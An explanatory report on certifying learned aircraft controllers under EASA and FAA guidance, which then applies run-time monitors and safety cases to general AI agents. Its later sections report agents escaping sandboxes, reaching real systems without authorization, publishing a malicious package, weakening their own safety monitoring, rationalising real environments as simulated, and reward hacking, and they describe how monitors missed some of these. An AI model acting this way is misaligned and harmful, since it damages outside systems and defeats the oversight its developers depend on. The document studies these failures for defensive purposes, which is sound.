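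Individual weights are still not traceable to requirements. Instead, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest guidance, the applicant declares the operating domain precisely and shows that the network behaves acceptably inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) derives such a domain for a collision-avoidance system, working from the concept of operations down to the conditions that the network itself must handle.

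EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in tests. The simplest such limit comes from testing on $n$ independent examples. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$e_{\text{service}} \le e_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $e$ is the share of wrong outputs. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that is wrong on 1 percent of the test examples is wrong at most 2.2 percent of the time in service.

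A statistical bound from testing works for a network that labels photographs if the test photographs are a fair sample of those it will see. A controller's commands change its next readings, so consecutive readings are not independent, and the tester has to count whole scenarios rather than individual readings. If those scenarios come from a simulator, the bound applies only to the controller's behavior in the simulator.

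### How much the human hands over

EASA sorts systems by the division of work between the AI and the person using it.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it |
| 1 | Helps someone perceive, analyse or choose | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Carries out decisions automatically | Oversees it and can override it |
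| 3A | Has full authority | Can step in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority | Takes no part |

A learned flight controller would probably be Level 2 if a pilot could override it and Level 3 on an aircraft with nobody aboard. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. The FAA has no scale for the relationship between pilots and automation. It treats that relationship as a human factors question that existing rules already address, unless AI introduces a new risk.

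According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. It will also initially exclude machine learning from any software or hardware item at level A or B. This rules out a network that directly controls an airliner's flight surfaces, where a failure could be catastrophic. The restriction to supervised learning excludes most of the policies in the earlier sections, whatever their level.

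### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised learning and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in data that isn't labeled with right answers), according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Rules for reinforcement learning are to follow.

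The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's non-binding concept papers are further ahead. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. It also extends learning assurance from training data to training scenarios, which have to be correct, complete and representative. A simulator generates the scenarios for most reinforcement learning, so an applicant would presumably have to show that the simulator meets the same standard.

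*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two other proposals. If no person is watching the aircraft, an independent automatic system could oversee it instead, which would give something like a Simplex monitor a formal role. An applicant could also lower the required assurance level by one by showing that the AI makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this reduction for the most catastrophic failures, and a special board would judge each case.

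The exclusion of levels A and B still appears to apply. Neither EASA's June announcement nor the summary of its approach it prepared for Asia-Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026) mentions lifting it.

There is also little sign of finished approvals. EASA has applied its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements written for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to begin with systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September summary lists guidance, proposals and research, but no approved system.

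### The American cruise-level adviser

The FAA handles unusual technology through issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant agree on the evidence that one project needs. Collins Aerospace used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that requires much more computation. Collins described the network, the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could meet its rules.

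The FAA approved a means of compliance, which defines what evidence is sufficient. Collins can use it to seek authorization under several of the FAA's equipment standards.

The Collins project avoided two of the main obstacles to certifying a learned controller. Its function is at level D, where about 3,000 failure-free hours can confirm the allowed failure rate, and the original algorithm can supply a correct answer for any test input. A policy learned from rewards usually has no such reference, so the approval is a weak precedent for certifying such a policy.

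The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses like this and move up as experience accumulates. It suggested in its 2024 roadmap that level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control, because nobody is aboard. Learned controllers could therefore reach small drones well before airliners. The agency also thought that focused research might produce internationally agreed methods for frozen networks in highly critical uses in three to five years.

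The FAA has since sponsored two reports that show how much is still missing. One of them, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026 from work that ended in September 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, whereas the preference in the roadmap was to use existing rules wherever they were adequate.

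The other report takes on level A directly. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build a safety argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They organize it around three properties that NASA and the FAA have been developing as an alternative to standards such as DO-178C:

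- Intent: the written behaviour is what people actually need.
- Correctness: the system does what is written, in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything else it does is harmless.

The FAA's roadmap identifies innocuity, the requirement that any unspecified behaviour have no unacceptable effect, as the largest challenge for AI, because a network may behave in ways that nobody asked for and no test has exposed. Even in one ambitious case, the network only estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional autopilot does the steering. The findings reported for that case are not FAA policy.

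### A standard for both regulators

Manufacturers want one process that both regulators accept, as they have for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The draft uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. When Bezzecchi and colleagues described it, the committee planned to publish it in mid-2026. It would cover only levels C and D because the members had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA's September summary doesn't mention the standard.

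EASA's main worry was that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA had a more basic objection, that the draft focused too much on how developers produce a network and too little on the trained network itself. It has therefore proposed that applicants write requirements for measurable properties of the trained network, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

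The FAA's emphasis suits learned controllers better in one respect, because a careful process can still produce a policy that exploits a simulator error, and only examining the policy can reveal this. But one of the proposed properties, precision, measures how closely the network's output matches the expected output in the data. Reinforcement learning provides no expected outputs, so precision would need a different definition.

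### What run-time assurance changes

Run-time assurance could avoid these difficulties, because it shifts much of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor and backup. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice for it, F3269. The first version, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft systems more generally. The practice lets an applicant include a function too complex to verify fully, provided that the applicant assures the monitor, the switch, the backup and the inputs they rely on.

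In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) examined whether run-time assurance could replace the usual process. They used Uber's concept for an electric air taxi as their example and worked through how its flight controls would be developed, first conventionally and then with run-time assurance around the automatic landing function.

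The monitored alternative also required analysis to determine which combinations of forward and vertical speed would keep the aircraft out of a vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. This calculation defines part of a recoverable set, so an error in it would undermine the monitor's protection.

Four years later, the FAA's roadmap still listed run-time assurance as a research topic with open questions. One is why the trusted system should be only the backup if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that it guarantees only safety. Auto GCAS, for example, can pull a jet away from the ground but cannot fly its mission. The FAA also asks whether designers have modelled the system correctly and how confident anyone can be in the backup. These questions are harder because the answers depend on measurements of the real aircraft.

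When several independent components would all have to fail to cause an accident, conventional aviation practice can allow some of them a lower assurance level, which would greatly benefit a monitored network. Durand and colleagues used similar reasoning to allow their runway detector to fail once in ten thousand approaches. But EASA's initial position, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, allows no reduction merely because the network is part of a larger system, and the FAA did not allow Collins such a reduction either. If regulators apply this to monitored networks too, adding a monitor will make the aircraft safer but will not make the network easier to certify.

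### The military argument

Military aircraft follow different rules, which makes them a useful place to see how the argument would change. The US military's airworthiness criteria, in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C, assume that engineers can verify a controller directly. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, write the usual reasoning as

$$C \land V \;\therefore\; S$$

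If engineers have verified the required properties of the controller ($C$) and the vehicle ($V$), they conclude that the aircraft is safe ($S$). Adding run-time assurance changes this to

$$C' \land R \land V' \;\therefore\; S$$

where $R$ stands for the properties of the safeguard, and $C'$ and $V'$ are simpler requirements on the controller and the vehicle. The safeguard here is a command filter based on barrier functions, like the one in the drone example.

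Rowanhill and colleagues searched the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems and found two criteria that a neural network could not practically meet by the listed methods. One requires engineers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan to verify all of the system's functions. For both, the researchers replaced direct verification of the network with an argument that every command passes through the filter and that the filter lets through only safe commands.

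This argument only partly satisfies the first criterion, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints describe. For example, a filter that prevents collisions does not protect against running out of fuel. The argument also holds only if the vehicle carries out the filtered command correctly, so a jammed control surface needs a separate argument.

Much of the work of producing this evidence remains. Engineers have to derive the barrier functions, show that the filter can satisfy all of them at once, set limits on disturbances and delays, and test unusual cases. To support the vehicle model, Rowanhill and colleagues suggest expert review, more detailed simulation and checks that the simulation is valid. The sim-to-real gap is therefore now in the filter's model instead of the network's training, and closing it still takes measurements on the real machine, as it did for the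 drone's monitor.

The architecture is abstract, and Rowanhill and colleagues did not use it to get an aircraft certified. They show that a military certifier could accept the reasoning without rewriting most of the criteria.

### A safety case for a reinforcement learning policy

Regulators also need evidence that the policy itself works well enough to need the safeguard only rarely. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose AMLAS-RL, which adapts an earlier method for supervised learning. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case. If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one.

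The data stage changes most, because a simulator replaces a fixed data set. Its dynamics must match the real machine's, its scenarios must cover the operating domain, and its sensor readings must resemble real ones. The policy must also encounter the important situations often enough during training. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

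Imrie and colleagues want the reward function recorded. They don't accept a high reward as evidence of safety, however, because a policy can earn one through unintended behaviour, known as reward hacking. In their delivery example, a vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

That vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. The developers tested it in 1,000 random trials, then passed it to the verification team, who ran 500 more and another 250 that began close to the obstacle.

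| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the random trials but failed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, a weakness that random trials alone would not have revealed. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage.

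The example also shows how a safety case can look stronger than its evidence. The 60 percent requirement has almost no margin, and a policy with a true success rate of 58 percent would still reach 60 percent in about one in ten sets of 1,000 trials. The time limit applies to each mission, but the tests report averages. A vehicle that spent no time in unsafe zones on half its missions and 31 steps on the other half would average 15.5 steps but break the limit on half its missions.

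The reward function doesn't contain the limit either. It subtracts 0.1 for every step in an unsafe zone, so the penalty for the twenty-first step is the same as for the first. The formal requirements also need checking, because as printed they use the code for hitting the obstacle instead of the code for reaching the goal, so they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results make clear that this is a slip in the paper, but a solver would have enforced the requirement as written.

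The example does not test the pattern's requirements for simulators, because Imrie and colleagues assumed that their simulator modelled the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation.

### Whether a deployed policy should keep learning

EASA and the FAA both want the network frozen before it enters service. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for reinforcement learning. They limit the claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment and operate in a world too complex for any finite training to cover. They argue that the best available policy in such a world never stops adapting.

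One argument for continued learning is that a fixed policy becomes outdated because its own actions change its surroundings, machines wear, goals change, and situations arise that training never included. The sim-to-real gap is one of the main examples. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a fixed policy eventually failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

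Their evidence from deployed systems comes from software services. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, collects new feedback and updates its model about every two hours. The updated model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft used continual learning to match drivers with riders and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue.

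These results carry over poorly to aircraft. A bad code suggestion is a minor annoyance, and the programmer responds to it immediately, but a flight controller may receive no sign of a dangerous flaw until the aircraft crashes. Its reward can even improve as the danger grows. The F-15's network, for example, followed its reference model more closely while its stability margin shrank. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal, and the arcing motor on the X-15 had a similar effect on the MH-96.

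Frequent updates also leave too little time to collect evidence about each version. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten thousand per hour takes 30,000 failure-free hours. An operator that updates every two hours would need 15,000 aircraft flying the new version at once to collect them. Dejavu could test some updates on older recordings, but its guarantee assumes that the machine does not change. Machines change as they wear, and adapting to wear is one of the main reasons for a controller to keep learning.

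Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection to continual learning by arguing that a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both are risky. They are right that a certificate issued for a new machine becomes less reliable as the machine wears. But developers can freeze the weights in flight and still release retrained versions once they have assured their safety, and the FAA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring the version in use. This is slower than continual learning, but it gives developers a chance to catch a bad update before it flies.

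They also recommend keeping a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unsafely. The Simplex architecture uses a verified monitor to trigger such a fallback, and its safety proof holds whether or not the controller learns. Rowanhill and colleagues designed their argument to cover networks that learn in operation, and Wilkinson and colleagues had already recommended monitoring and a fallback for adaptive controllers in their report for the FAA. The case for continual learning is therefore strongest for a controller that improves fuel use or comfort within limits that a fixed safeguard enforces.

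The safeguard would still need maintenance. If a drone's braking weakens, a learning controller may adjust, but its monitor will keep using the old braking strength until someone measures it again. Where no safe backup exists, as in the last seconds before touchdown, regulators have good reason to prefer a frozen policy, because the controller that lands the aircraft should be the one that people tested.

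## What carries over to general autonomous agents

A general autonomous agent is usually a language model with access to tools. Given an instruction such as "pay this month's invoices", it plans some steps and carries them out by running programs, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. It reads the result of each step before planning the next, so it works in a feedback loop, much like a flight controller. As with a learned controller, nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

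The safety argument for the Simplex architecture seems well suited to general autonomous agents because it holds whatever the untrusted controller does. However, it depends on conditions that engineers can meet for a drone near a wall but only partly meet in an office or a kitchen.

| Condition | Drone near a wall | Office agent with software tools | Household robot directed by language |
|---|---|---|---|
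| Measurable state | Distance and speed | Balances and files, but not what people do with an email | Its own position, less reliably what a container holds |
| Definable unsafe set | Touching the wall | Paying over a limit, but hardly "misleading a customer" | Collisions, and hazards that someone has listed |
| Safe backup | Braking | Cancelling and restoring, until something leaves the office | Stopping, unless the stove is on |
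| Time to intervene | Fractions of a second | As long as necessary, if the action waits for approval | Seconds during a movement, longer before it starts |
| Simple monitor out of the controller's reach | Distance check on a separate computer | Permission check on a separate server | Simple for a speed limit, complex for judging a plan |

### Measuring the state and defining harm

Measurement can be more accurate inside a computer system than in aviation. A bank balance has no sensor noise, and a file system can list exactly which files exist. Effects outside the system are harder to measure. If an agent emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer, the relevant state includes who has read it and whom they have told, which no program can look up.

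Defining the unsafe states is harder still. For the drone, one inequality is enough. Researchers who work on language-directed robots often write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied constraints of this kind to a robot's task plan, whereas much earlier work on safety around people concerned the physical space they share with the robot. A rule against paying before someone approves could read

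$$(\neg\,\text{pay})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{approved}$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. A program can check this exactly. But the rule is wrong for most offices, because after a single approval it no longer forbids anything, and the agent could pay the same invoice ten times without breaking it. The rule needs a separate approval for each payment.

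Someone also has to decide whether "approved" is true. In an office, a database entry can record this. For a robot, whether "the mug is above the laptop" is true is judged using a camera and an object-recognition network, so the exact logic relies on an uncertain measurement.

### An office agent that pays bills

Suppose an agent handles the bills and files of a small company. The backup is a short program that suspends the agent, cancels all queued payments and restores files from saved versions. The recoverable set is then the set of states from which this program can undo whatever the agent has done.

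| Action | What undoing it requires | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Deleting the draft | Allow |
| Move a file to the bin | Restoring it within 30 days | Allow |
| Edit a file | An earlier saved version | Allow while the original is still saved |
| Queue a payment | Cancelling it before it leaves | Allow |
| Release a payment early, empty the bin, send an email | Impossible | Ask a person |

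The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each request before it takes effect. If the company starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leads to another recoverable state, the company stays recoverable however badly the agent plans.

As with the drone, the delays have to be right. Suppose payments are held for 24 hours, and an accountant prints the queue at 9:00 each morning and finishes checking it by 11:00. If the agent enters a payment at 9:01, it misses that day's list and is sent at 9:01 the next day, possibly before the accountant has reached it. The hold therefore has to last 26 hours, or 74 over a weekend when nobody checks the queue. Choosing 24 hours because the queue is checked daily leaves out the time the check takes, which is the same mistake as ignoring the drone's reaction time.

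Labelling each action as reversible or irreversible is not enough, because reversible actions can add up to an irreversible one. If the file system keeps the 50 most recent versions of each document, the agent can undo any single edit, but after 50 edits the original is gone. Similarly, the company might let payments under $100 leave immediately because it could bear the loss of one, but sixty payments of $90 come to $5,400. The monitor has to treat the running total of payments and the number of saved versions as part of the state.

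OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that when a model works for hours or days, a monitor has to consider the whole sequence of steps. Each step may look acceptable even if the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them. If the agent deletes the payroll file on payday, someone can restore it from the backup the next morning, but the staff get their pay late. Stopping the agent can also do harm, for example when it has paid only 60 of 100 employees. Databases deal with this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A payroll run could work the same way, but the robot with the stove on can't group its physical actions like this.

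Email remains the weak point. If the agent sends 80 messages a day and a person reads each one first, the agent saves little work. If nobody reads them, the recoverable-set argument doesn't cover them, so the safeguard's miss probability $r$ is 1 for any harm an email can do. The language model then has to be reliable enough by itself, like the learned controller in an aircraft just before touchdown.

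### Measured results from rule enforcement

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a monitor that works roughly like the one in the office. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For instance, the software asks the user before a money transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

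They first tested it on a coding agent with 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent ran a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17 percent of the alarms were false. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was asked for. That leaves 31 possible misses, 22 of them in the category of programs that leak information through side effects such as their timing.

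The 17 percent false-alarm share comes from a test in which every request invited harm. In an ordinary office most requests are innocent, so the share could be much higher. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a set of rules flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 2 percent of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, the rules would raise nine real alarms and about 200 false ones. A person reviewing these alarms would see about 22 harmless actions for every harmful one, and would probably stop reading them carefully.

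The second test used a benchmark of household tasks. Without the rules, the agent completed up to 79 percent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it completed none. The rules also blocked some useful work, lowering the completion rate for safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

Twelve rules covered about 250 hazardous cases. These cases are far from a random sample of what people ask household robots to do, since 96 of them fell under a single rule about pouring liquids. With a random sample of that size, a clean record would put the hazard rate below about 1.2 percent, but that bound doesn't apply here. The pouring rule allows pouring only into objects on a list, such as houseplants. A list of permitted objects fails safely when something new turns up, but it also leads the robot to refuse some harmless requests.

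Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model write them. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some covered only what was in the examples, so a rule protecting configuration files missed similar files. For the household tasks, the paper reports a figure of 95.56 percent, described in one place as the share of hazardous cases stopped and in another as precision, the share of alarms that were justified. It also reports a recall, the share of hazards caught, of 70.96 percent. If that recall is correct, the generated rules missed 29 percent of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants, while another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

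Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task, so computing time is not an obstacle. Asking a person takes far longer.

RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), combines the two ways of making rules. A separate, trusted language model translates general safety rules into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings, and a module based on formal methods then produces a plan that satisfies them. The planning step can be exact, but if the language model overlooks a hazard or describes it wrongly, the plan will satisfy the wrong rules.

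### Time to intervene

An office agent is easier to protect than a drone in one respect, because most software actions can wait for a safety check. A drone keeps moving while its monitor calculates, but a payment can be held for a minute or a day until the check finishes. This advantage applies only to actions that must pass a check before they run. A monitor that reads the agent's logs can notice a problem and stop the agent only after it has acted.

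An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long it can take to stop an agent. During training, an agent in a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an external chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

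OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. Halting when the system fails is good safety engineering, because a broken safeguard then stops the agent instead of letting it run unchecked. The halt also acts on the shared computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's measures.

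An agent that takes one action every five seconds would have taken about 1,940 actions in the September incident between its first successful query and the end of the run. If someone had ordered the new 35-second halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have taken about 187. Only seven of those would have come during the halt itself, because most of the remaining delay is the time it takes to notice the problem. Even 187 actions are far too many for an agent that can empty a bin or release payments, so a fast halt can't replace a check before each irreversible action.

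### When the simulation is real

Before an agent gets such powers, its developers test it in an artificial environment. For the controllers in the earlier sections, the danger was that the simulator differed from reality. With software agents, developers can also accidentally connect the test environment to real systems. A policy in a flight simulator cannot crash a real aircraft, but an agent in a test network uses the same tools and protocols as one on the internet, so one wrong network setting can give it internet access.

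*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in which this happened. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Over seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

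In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It had withdrawn that interpretation by September. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the record, editing what it saw to make clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system.

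An agent's description of its surroundings is therefore a poor measurement of the state. Unlike a flight controller acting on false readings from a bad sensor, the model here had mostly accurate readings and explained them away. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and had seen milder forms of it before. One model, an internal research system, stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

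Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. The company has since built one, a simulated replica in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models are probably better, but these figures don't measure how often they would do the same in the real world, because they acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replica.

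A drone's policy has no concept of a simulator and responds to the readings it gets. A language model adds a new component to the sim-to-real gap because it may notice that it is in a test, or wrongly conclude that it is, and act differently. More realistic tests would reduce this problem but make it more harmful to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Isolation has to protect the outside world whatever the prompt tells the model. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

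### A monitor out of the agent's reach

In the laboratory rover, only the partition with the monitor could command the motors. An office can copy this arrangement by keeping the bank password on a separate server that runs the permission check. The agent can then request a payment but cannot make one itself.

Isolation works only if the designers have identified every connection an agent could use. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the route led through an internal service meant for fetching software packages, which agents that were supposed to be separate also used as a message board. Such a channel also undermines redundancy, because agents that can exchange messages are no longer independent checks on each other. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents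 had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

Keeping the monitor simple conflicts with making it thorough. A few lines of code can check whether a supplier is on a list, but deciding whether a day's work is heading towards something the user would reject generally takes another language model. That monitor may be as hard to verify as the agent, so its developers have to measure how often it fails. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses low in severity. The monitor can pause a session and leave the decision to the user. Its first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

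A monitor that reads the agent's own reasoning also shares a source of error with it. Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably, and the classifiers that guard its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor designed to review the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The drone with one camera has the same problem, since its controller and monitor both fail to detect the glass. A check on network addresses would not have depended on the model's reasoning.

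The effectiveness of the monitor and isolation also depends on where the agent works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. During internal use, employees run the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. This move expands the operating domain and removes isolation, the strongest independent barrier, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on software that screens its actions.

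### The case for proofs, and the objections

Some researchers want stronger guarantees than tests and monitors can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, and may be a proof that no violation can occur or a sound upper bound on the probability of one.

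The drone's monitor is a small example. Its world model is a pair of equations for speed and distance, its specification is not to touch the wall, and its verifier is the stopping-distance calculation. Extending this to general agents is attractive because a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that no tester thought of. Anthropic's exercises missed one such situation. The advantage grows as agents become more capable, because they can do more things that their tests never covered.

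Critics object mainly to the world model. Engineers have good equations for a falling drone, but a verifier would have no complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour. Even with perfect rules, a prediction needs accurate data about the present state, which nobody can collect for a city or a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that much of the body's RNA is still unexplained.

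Advocates have a partial answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which says the model has to include only the effects that matter for the specification. Where there is uncertainty, the model should, if feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The drone's monitor did this by assuming the weakest braking seen in trials.

The method works for braking because the range is narrow and a few hundred trials can establish it. It works much less well for the office agent's emails. If the model allows the recipient to do anything a person might do with a message, some possible response will be harmful, and the verifier will reject every email. If the model rules out unlikely responses, the verifier can approve emails, but the proof depends on an untested guess about how people behave. Payments are easier because the bank's records already define what a transfer does.

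Critics also note that engineers have had formal methods for decades and seldom use them. Advocates reply that the past is a poor guide, since AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and may soon be needed against much stronger adversaries. So far they have been right about the effort proofs take. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

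Cheaper proofs are directly useful for monitors. The office agent's permission check, payment queue and version store are ordinary programs whose requirements people can write down, and a company might now afford to prove the programs correct. That would deal with bugs in the monitor, and proofs about the software underneath could help with isolation. A proof of the code can't establish that the accountant finishes by 11:00, that the supplier on the approved list is genuine or, for a robot, that the brakes still work.

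*Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. One reason it gives is that developers who offered only verified tools could not compete with those who offered generally capable systems. A regulator could change companies' incentives but could not supply the missing world model, so the lack of that model is the more basic objection.

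AI companies have begun to adopt the older idea of a safety case, which can combine proofs with tests and measurements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they probably can't easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

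How hard an agent is to certify depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. If it can only queue payments and edit files, most of the safety case can be about the permission check, the length of the payment hold and the saved file versions, all of which people can prove or measure. If it can also write to customers without review, the case needs evidence about how the language model behaves, gathered again for each new version of the model.
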